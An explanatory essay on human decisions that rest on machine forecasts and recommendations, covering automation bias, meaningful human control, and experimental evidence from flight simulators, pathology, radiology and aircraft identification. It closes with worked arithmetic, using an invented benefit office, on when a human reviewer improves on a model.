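# Human decisions that rest on machine forecasts and recommendations

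## What does it mean to keep a decision that a machine has prepared?

Many organisations ask a person to make a decision that a computer model has already worked on. A weather forecaster issues a storm track after several models have computed one. A ship's officer steers by a position that a receiver has calculated from satellite signals, and a loan officer sees a credit score before she reads the application. A *formally retained decision* is one that law, professional rules or custom still assign to a person, although a machine has prepared it. A *machine recommendation* is any output that reaches the person before they decide, whether a forecast, score, ranking, alert or proposed choice, even if the people who use it don't call it a recommendation.

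In an invented case, a caseworker in a housing-benefit office decides whether claimants get paid. Overnight, a model combines each new claim with tax and employment records and estimates the probability that the claimant is not entitled. It sorts the files with the most doubtful first and attaches a proposed outcome to each, either pay or refuse. In the morning she works through the list, and no decision leaves the office without her signature.

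### Informing, recommending, and acting unless stopped

The office could use this model in three ways. It could show the caseworker the records and the estimated probability and leave the conclusion to her, in which case the machine informs. It could show her a proposed outcome and wait for her to accept or change it, in which case the machine recommends. Or it could send every letter at five o'clock unless she has blocked it, in which case the machine acts unless stopped. If she falls behind, the first two arrangements only delay some claims, but the third refuses claims whose files she hasn't opened.

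People often call such set-ups *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, each output before it takes effect. The machine that recommends clearly fits this definition, but the machine that acts unless stopped fits only as long as the caseworker can actually see and block each letter before five. Informing and recommending also overlap, since even a list that only sorts files is in effect a recommendation about which ones she should focus on while she is fresh.

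The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. For borderline cases where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises the organisation to treat the system as if it ran on its own and to design its oversight accordingly. The reasoning is that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it adds nothing to it. Some authors call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS's advice is practical and is not an interpretation of the law, which has its own criteria for automated decisions.

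### Keeping the choice and losing what comes before it

In the engineering psychology paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided tasks more finely, into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The three also warned that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their work.

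In the benefit office, the model gathers information by picking which tax years and employers' records to attach, and analyses it by turning those records into a probability. The caseworker then chooses, and a mailing system acts on her choice. The decision is formally hers, but by the time she makes it, the model has largely settled what she knows. If the matching software attaches another man's wages to a claim because the two men share a name and a date of birth, the probability jumps, the file moves to the top of the list, the summary line reads "undeclared income", and the system proposes refusal. The caseworker sees four signs that seem to support each other, and if she looks for confirmation on the same screen she will find it, because all four come from the same wrong record.

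If a mailing system prints and posts whatever a caseworker has decided, the decision is still hers in every sense that a claimant would care about. But if a machine gathers and analyses the evidence, she may have little left to decide. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, writes that before recruiters and credit officers click "approve", software has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often the approval makes no difference to the outcome. The division of labour alone cannot settle that either, because a caseworker can take back part of the gathering by telephoning the employer.

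### Right and wrong reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and to discount evidence against it, or never to look for any. Experimenters have measured it in many settings. It can lead to *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the caseworker refuses the man with the wrong wages because the list recommended it. It can also lead to *omission errors*, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The caseworker makes one if a file near the bottom contains a payslip that contradicts the declared income and she pays the claim because no flag appeared.

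*Overreliance* is narrower than either error. It means following the machine when it is wrong and the person could have done better. If the stray wages had looked ordinary and the employer had gone out of business, refusing the claim would still have been a commission error, but it would be odd to call it overreliance because she had no way of doing better. *Underreliance* means rejecting the machine when it is right. A general reluctance to use such tools is called *algorithm aversion*. An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether wise or not. *Appropriate reliance* means following the machine when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

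A count of overrides does not show whether they corrected errors or introduced them. Suppose a model proposes the wrong outcome in 20 of 400 files, and a caseworker overrides 10 of its proposals. If all 10 overrides are of wrong proposals, she cuts the errors from 20 to 10, but if all 10 are of right ones, she raises the errors from 20 to 30. In both cases she agreed with the model 97.5 per cent of the time.

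### Seventy-two seconds

A caseworker with 400 files to sign in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no break. In that time she can read a summary and a proposed outcome and perhaps open one attachment, but she cannot phone an employer. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 files a day, or 12 per cent. If she picked those 48 at random and signed the rest unread, she would come across, on average, 2.4 of the 20 wrong proposals.

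She would start at the top of the list, so the model's ranking would also determine which claims she checks. This helps claimants whom the model wrongly doubts, but it does not catch the claims it wrongly passes, because those are at the bottom. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists preselection as an aid to good oversight, because a reviewer with fewer outputs to check can understand each one better. That seems right as long as the tool that selects the files does not miss the same errors as the tool that scored them.

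Seventy-two seconds is sometimes enough. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a glance, with judging whether it shows an offence. The time condition therefore depends on how long a reviewer has and how long a competent check takes, and an office can work out both before it assigns anyone to the list.

### What philosophers and regulators mean by control

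The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners wanted humans to keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that a person's presence in the loop does little to show that she has meaningful control. She may have a button but lack the information to know when to press it. She may influence one part of a process but not the morally important part, or circumstances may prevent her from responding as she should.

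According to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility, people control an action when the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is also their own. A person whose severe phobia of open spaces stops them from going outside to help someone in the street fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. When applied to machines, the first requirement is called *tracking* and the second *tracing*.

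Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test, which follows Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that apparently separated wolves from huskies very well but was in fact detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A benefit model can fail in the same way if it flags claims from certain postcodes. Its record may look respectable if claims from those postcodes happen to contain more mistakes, but a claimant's score would stay the same even if every paper in their file were corrected.

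Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commander carries the responsibility, while the commander accepts the responsibility but overrates the weapon, so no one satisfies the condition. The same gap can arise in the benefit office if the supplier's engineers know that the score is poor for self-employed claimants but assume that caseworkers allow for it, while the caseworker knows that her name is on the letter but assumes that the score is sound.

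In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, control can come from designers, managers or legislators rather than the caseworker. A benefit system could therefore meet both of the theory's conditions even if the person who signs the decisions never changes one. Meeting the conditions also doesn't prevent wrongdoing. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it in this sense, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call control necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

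Philosophers still disagree about which reasons a system should track, and whose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes one difficulty. If the system tracks whatever motivates the person in charge, such as a manager's savings target, then it responds to that person but perhaps not to any reason that should count. If it must instead track reasons that should count, and some of those apply to everyone, then tracking them no longer shows who controls the system.

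Sterz and colleagues ask a narrower question about what makes an individual overseer effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an objection that the office ignores by default. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. She needs *self-control*, which she can lose if she is exhausted or the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. She also needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly. The first three together make her morally responsible, and adding the fourth makes her effective.

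A list of controls and permissions does not cover the demand about intentions, which matters in offices. Sterz and colleagues give the case of a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The EDPS cites a real failure of this sort in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, where many employees approved debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

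The EDPS judges oversight by its results, calling it "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard is in one respect more demanding than that of Sterz and colleagues, but it has a strange consequence. If the caseworker had every power and virtue on their list, and the model happened to make no mistakes this month, she would change nothing, and an office that looked only at outcomes would have to conclude that her oversight was worthless.

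When a person formally keeps a decision, the question is whether the person who signs it has control. Control by designers or legislators is valuable but can't answer that question. The EDPS is right to ask that control have an effect, since a power nobody ever uses is hard to distinguish from no power at all, but the effect has to appear only where there is a reason for it. *Meaningful control* therefore means that the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when there is reason to. It comes in degrees, as Sterz and colleagues also say of effectiveness.

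Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, roughly, a competent person knows what to do and can do it, which epistemic access and the other conditions already cover. Competence is still worth testing separately, because it can fade. *Deskilling* is losing the ability to do or check a task unaided after long use of a machine for it. A deskilled caseworker may have the whole file in front of her and still not see what is odd about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a harder problem in 1983, which the EDPS quotes: organisations install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

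Formal authority to override a machine may also make little difference in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a person's capability to intervene, which includes permission, skill and willingness, from the feasibility of intervening in a given case, which depends on effort, delay and cost. A caseworker with the right to override may still let wrong refusals stand if each override requires a written report that takes half an hour. Sometimes people lack even the right to intervene. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied it, according to the EDPS.

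People in such a position may still take the blame. Madeleine Elish, whose work the EDPS cites, calls them a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead takes up a principle from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility should be in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control. Overseers seem to notice whether they have that control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash.

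An organisation can check for most of this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software, pairs conditions for human review with measurable signs, among them the share of deliberately planted faults that a reviewer catches unaided. For any decision that a machine has prepared, five questions show how much control the person keeps:

1. Can the person consult evidence about the case that does not come from the machine?
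2. Does the person have at least as much time for each decision as a competent check takes?
3. Could the person do the task, or find an error in it, without the machine's help?
4. Can the person override the recommendation at a bearable cost, and does the override take effect?
5. When the recommendation is wrong and the available evidence shows it, does the outcome actually change?

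## What is automation bias, and how strong is it in experiments?

It is easier to tell in an experiment than in an office whether a person should have agreed with a machine. The experimenter decides in advance which machine recommendations will be wrong, leaves the evidence against them in plain view, and counts how often people follow them anyway. Psychologists were doing this in flight simulators by the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots who flew with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their definition includes a cause, a mental short cut, as well as the errors. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but they can easily reproduce the errors.

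### Twelve planted failures

One of these early experiments compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each sat at a simple flight simulator and continuously used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid displayed a message at each event showing which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

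The experiment had 100 events, spread over eight runs of about eight minutes each. The aid displayed nothing at six of the events, and at another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Students without the aid saw no such instructions, so only the missed events can be compared between the groups to measure the aid's effect directly.

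The aid still raised the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who didn't. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85. On the 12 where it failed, they got fewer than six right and the unaided students nearly all. Students with the aid therefore got about eleven more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, a loss that the overall score doesn't show. Their overall score was also almost exactly the 88 that a student would have got by only following the aid.

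Professional pilots made a similar mistake on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). A warning display reported an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, but later said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots' own accounts of how carefully they checked may also be unreliable, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

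*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 1992 experiment in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them complied, but a quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The electronic checklist therefore accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate.

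### Counting the judgments that advice overturns

A pathologist and a program may both estimate that a tissue sample is 40 per cent tumour without either influencing the other. Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence of influence. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, found that this was the most common measure. But it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone, like the pilots with the traditional checklist.

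In a stricter method, each person makes a judgment before seeing the recommendation and another afterwards. Researchers call it a *negative consultation* when wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment, and a *positive consultation* when correct advice fixes a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25 per cent threshold as the true value.

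In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to the same side as the program's. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, which is within the range of 6 to 11 per cent in an earlier review of medical studies.

The 7 per cent is a share of all aided estimates, including many where the error could not occur because the program was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The chance that a wrong recommendation overturns a right judgment must therefore be higher than 7 per cent. However, some of the 38 moves may have been unrelated to the program. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of a threshold anyway, and no group repeated the task unaided to show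 how often.

The threshold also produces an oddity of its own. Suppose the true figure is 30, the expert first says 28, and the program's estimate is 20. An expert who splits the difference arrives at 24 and counts as biased, although splitting the difference is often a sensible way to use a second opinion. For estimates on a scale, researchers therefore also calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

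A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The expert who moves from 28 to 24 has a weight of 0.5. On a variant of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51, which they describe as moderate anchoring on the program. Whether that is too much depends on how good the program is. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable when the advice is independent and about as good as the person's own estimate, and the experts were more accurate with the program's help. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But they also moved towards the program's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own, which looks more like bias.

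### Cadets, students and aircraft silhouettes

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave participants seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In the same round, participants then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

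The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. The rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public in a separate analysis that kept only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

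Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and guessing would have given 50. People who are guessing have little reason to defend a first answer, so it seems odd to call it bias when they give it up. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and both the technology and people's experience of it had changed in between.

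Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Much of what the experiment measured may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. The cadets switched nearly twice as often after reading that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

The figures so far look further apart than they are, because they have different denominators.

| Experiment | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
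|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students with the aid | Wrong instructions obeyed | Wrong instructions | 65% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts | Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | All aided estimates | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to wrong AI advice | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% (adjusted) |

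Even with the same denominator, the simulator students would show far more automation bias than the cadets. One likely reason is that nobody asked the students for their own judgment first. Agudo and colleagues, in a study included in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a view were significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Asking for a first judgment makes the bias easier to measure but probably also reduces it. A caseworker who opens a file with "refuse" already filled in is more like the simulator students than the cadets.

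Some of the largest effects in the review come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, and a wrong automated diagnosis cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from about 85 to 42 per cent and that of other physicians from 86 to 27 per cent.

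Experience seems to protect people only partly, and only against some kinds of error. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists were more likely to accept a score that was too high, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 pilot study as finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

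A few experiments found no such bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people a score to help them decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants followed a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch, so they used the machine selectively, when it agreed with a stereotype they already held. Two other studies in Romeo and Conti's review, by Selten and colleagues and by Bashkirova and Krpan, also found that people mainly followed recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. This pattern would not show up in a task about gauges, because nobody has prior opinions about them, but it could matter a good deal in a benefit office.

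### Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can hide what went wrong and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that address only some of the causes. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine, from *strong* automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. A person can also fall between the two, by looking at the contrary reading without taking it in.

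The original definition explains automation bias as a way to save effort. Checking takes time and attention, and people are tempted to skip it when an aid is usually right. Two experiments give fairly direct evidence for this. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. Romeo and Conti review a personnel-selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

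If people are saving effort, however, they don't always notice it. Skitka's students said the task was equally hard, and that they tried equally hard, whether or not they had the aid. Those with the aid also kept the joystick on target no better than those without it, though they might have done so if the aid had freed some of their attention.

Reviewers have found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. This suggests that the bias does not depend on divided attention, which could explain the simulator results without any mental short cut because participants had to do the joystick task while monitoring the gauges. When Skitka repeated the experiment with students working alone or in pairs, the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. However, the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to work through, which weakens the evidence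 that adding a second person does not help.

Time pressure has similarly mixed effects. The experts made half of the pathology estimates against a ten-second countdown, and the number of negative consultations was the same with and without it, 19 out of 280. They did give the program more weight when hurried, 0.54 against 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues report that the estimates in the negative consultations were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be due to chance. People seem to rely on the machine more when they are short of attention, but they seem to rely on it at other times too.

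The most intuitive explanation for automation bias is that people learn to trust a machine that has been right before, and several findings support it. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. Duan and colleagues found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, but rarely assume that one human coworker is reliable because another was.

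Trust leaves much of people's reliance on machines unexplained. In a dermatology study by Küper and colleagues, it accounted for at most 24 per cent of the variation in how far people relied on the AI. Skitka's students obeyed most of their aid's wrong instructions, and this can't have been because they overestimated its accuracy. They estimated that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94.

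People are bad at watching for things that hardly ever happen, so the rarity of a machine's errors has an effect of its own. In the simulator, a student without the aid had to notice something about every 40 seconds. A student with it had to notice something unprompted only six times in 67 minutes, or about once every eleven minutes, which made a busy lookout job dull. Rarity could also be why people make more errors with very accurate machines, so that finding doesn't show whether trust or rarity is the cause.

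A missing warning may be especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen shows the person where to look. In another study from Romeo and Conti's review, Matzen and colleagues found that people found it harder to notice when an AI missed a target than when it raised a false alarm. This is not a general rule, however, because in Skitka's experiment wrong instructions harmed performance more than missing ones did.

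The last possible explanation is that people shift responsibility to the aid. People who share a task with others often work less hard at it, which psychologists call *social loafing*, and Aviation Today reports Skitka's suggestion that they do the same with a computer. Among her students, those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered this question afterwards, so some who had relied on the aid may have been describing or excusing what they did.

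Experimenters have also tried to increase people's sense of responsibility, with little success. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing responsibility did not lead people to check more. When a person formally retains a decision, requiring their signature is also a way of telling them they are accountable, so it may have little effect if they do not already feel that the decision is theirs.

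### When people reject the machine, and when they should defer

There is also plenty of evidence that people trust machines too little. Dietvorst and colleagues, who named *algorithm aversion* in 2015, found that people tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of about 0.45, whereas Rosbach and colleagues put the usual weight for outside advice at around 0.3.

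These results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, and people who have not may still assume that it is competent and objective. Knowledge of AI may also matter. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that those with the least knowledge of AI were more inclined to reject its advice, those with a moderate amount were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with the most struck the best balance between the two.

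People's opinions of a machine are a poor guide to how they use it. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same kind of diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality but still relied on it. Their ratings suggested algorithm aversion, but their diagnoses looked more like automation bias.

Aversion is also easy to overcount. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for the public, far above their rates of automation bias. But they define aversion as not switching when the AI was right, and their totals appear to include people who had already given the answer that the AI recommended. The analysis uses 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the roughly 519 in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with advice in 44 per cent).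 The AI was right in roughly half of those rounds, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of the rounds in which it was right. Given how well they did in practice, most of them had probably been right from the start, so these figures can't show that aversion was the bigger problem.

It may be rational to defer to a program against one's own judgment if one is unsure and the program has a better record. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection and reply that bias depends on whether reliance exceeds what the machine's actual performance warrants, not on how confident the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. He knows the scoring system was built on data that included too few such people, but accepts its "high risk" label because the system has generally served him well. If the label turns out to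 be wrong, he was biased, however unsure he was.

The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the machine. The argument is much weaker without such a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 negative consultations in the pathology study as strong automation bias, but the experts could only use their own judgment to tell which of the program's estimates were bad, and experts often disagree on this task. The experts in the study had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and may not have remembered them. An expert who followed the program in those circumstances may have made a reasonable decision that happened to be wrong.

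An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is better evidence that people sometimes defer for no good reason. Participants in a game about trust saw a partner's past behaviour and judged how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent chose to cooperate when they received no advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. That doesn't fit well with the aircraft experiment, where the label hardly mattered. Perhaps people expect a computer to be good at reading patterns of behaviour but think that anyone can compare the shapes of wings, though neither experiment tested this.

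### From the laboratory to the office

The number of mistakes a machine causes at work depends on how often it is wrong and how often people then follow it. Experiments mainly measure how often people follow it, because the experimenter sets the failure rate or picks cases that will produce enough failures. Skitka's aid failed at 12 events in 100, the program made substantial errors on about half of the tissue images, and half of the advice about aircraft was wrong by design. If a workplace tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and people follow it in 65 per cent of those, as the simulator students did, it would lead them into 1.3 mistakes per 100 cases. But the 65 per cent may not apply at work, since errors this rare could be even harder to notice.

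Laboratory experiments also remove much of what people use to catch mistakes. The pathology experts worked without the patient's clinical background, and a countdown on a screen is different from the pressure of a day's caseload. A caseworker can ask a colleague or telephone an employer, and may have learned over the years which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. She may also have stopped checking for errors long ago, which an hour-long experiment can't show. Most participants knew that they were in a test and had been told that the machine could be wrong, which should have made them more careful than they would be at work. The phantom engine fire is still the result that casts the most doubt on the hope that professionals do better when it counts, because it involved trained pilots in a realistic cockpit, and all of them could correctly describe the procedure afterwards.

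Accidents provide evidence of automation bias in real work, but they don't show how often it occurs. During the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays. To measure how strong the bias was among these crews, we would also need to know how often operators stopped the system from firing on an aircraft it had misclassified.

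## When does a person with the final say improve on the machine alone?

A person with the final say can correct a machine's errors, but can also spoil its right answers. The accuracy of the two together is therefore:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the machine + share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

Suppose a benefit model proposes the right outcome in 900 of 1,000 claims, and two caseworkers, Ruth and Martin, each review all of the proposals. Ruth corrects 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly changes 20 of the 900 right proposals, which raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. Martin corrects 30 errors but wrongly changes 50 right proposals, so his review lowers accuracy to 88 per cent. The office would do better to issue the model's proposals without Martin's review.

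When a machine is more accurate, the person reviewing its answers has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *q* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *r* the share of its right answers that the person spoils, the pair's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q* − *ar*. This is higher than *a* only if *q*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Ruth is 18 times as likely and Martin 5.4 times, so only Ruth improves on the machine. With a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and even Ruth would lower the accuracy.

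### When an override is worth making

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the machine turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If both mistakes are equally bad, overrides help on average only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. It was wrong in 40 of Ruth's 60 overrides, or 67 per cent, and in 30 of Martin's 80, or 38 per cent. With more than two possible outcomes, the machine must be wrong in a larger share of overrides, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another. If the person finds the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, that share must exceed two-thirds.

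Overrides that help on average can also do harm in one group of cases. If 20 of Ruth's 60 overrides concerned self-employed claimants and only 5 of those corrected an error, she would do better to accept the model's answers for the self-employed. Her other 40 overrides would then correct 35 errors and spoil 5 right answers, and the office would reach 93 per cent.

The threshold for overriding the machine changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If a wrong refusal does harm *R* and a wrong payment does harm *P*, changing a refusal to a payment is worthwhile when the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds *P*/(*P* + *R*). An office that considers a wrong refusal four times as bad as a wrong payment should want its caseworkers to overturn a refusal if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but to stop a payment only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being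 wrong. If all of Martin's overrides turned refusals into payments, he prevented 30 wrong refusals, which are as harmful as 120 wrong payments, and caused 50 wrong payments, so he reduced the total harm even though he made the office less accurate.

### Why 95 per cent acceptance proves little

An acceptance rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer rejects the right proposals. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 claims. A flawless reviewer rejects only the 50 errors, and so accepts 95 per cent of the model's proposals. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth file without opening it also accepts 95 per cent, but she would correct only two or three errors and spoil about 47 right answers, which would lower the office's accuracy to about 90.5 per cent.

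To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the correct outcomes and preferably also the answer each person would have given alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of them used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, or at least one of the pair:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

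relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Someone who always accepts the machine's answer scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Suppose that Ruth and Martin would each get 800 of the 1,000 claims right unaided, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with those of the 90 per cent model. Their results could then break down like this:

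| First answer | Model's proposal | Claims | Right in the end with Ruth | Right in the end with Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 160 | 130 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All claims | | 1,000 | 920 | 880 |

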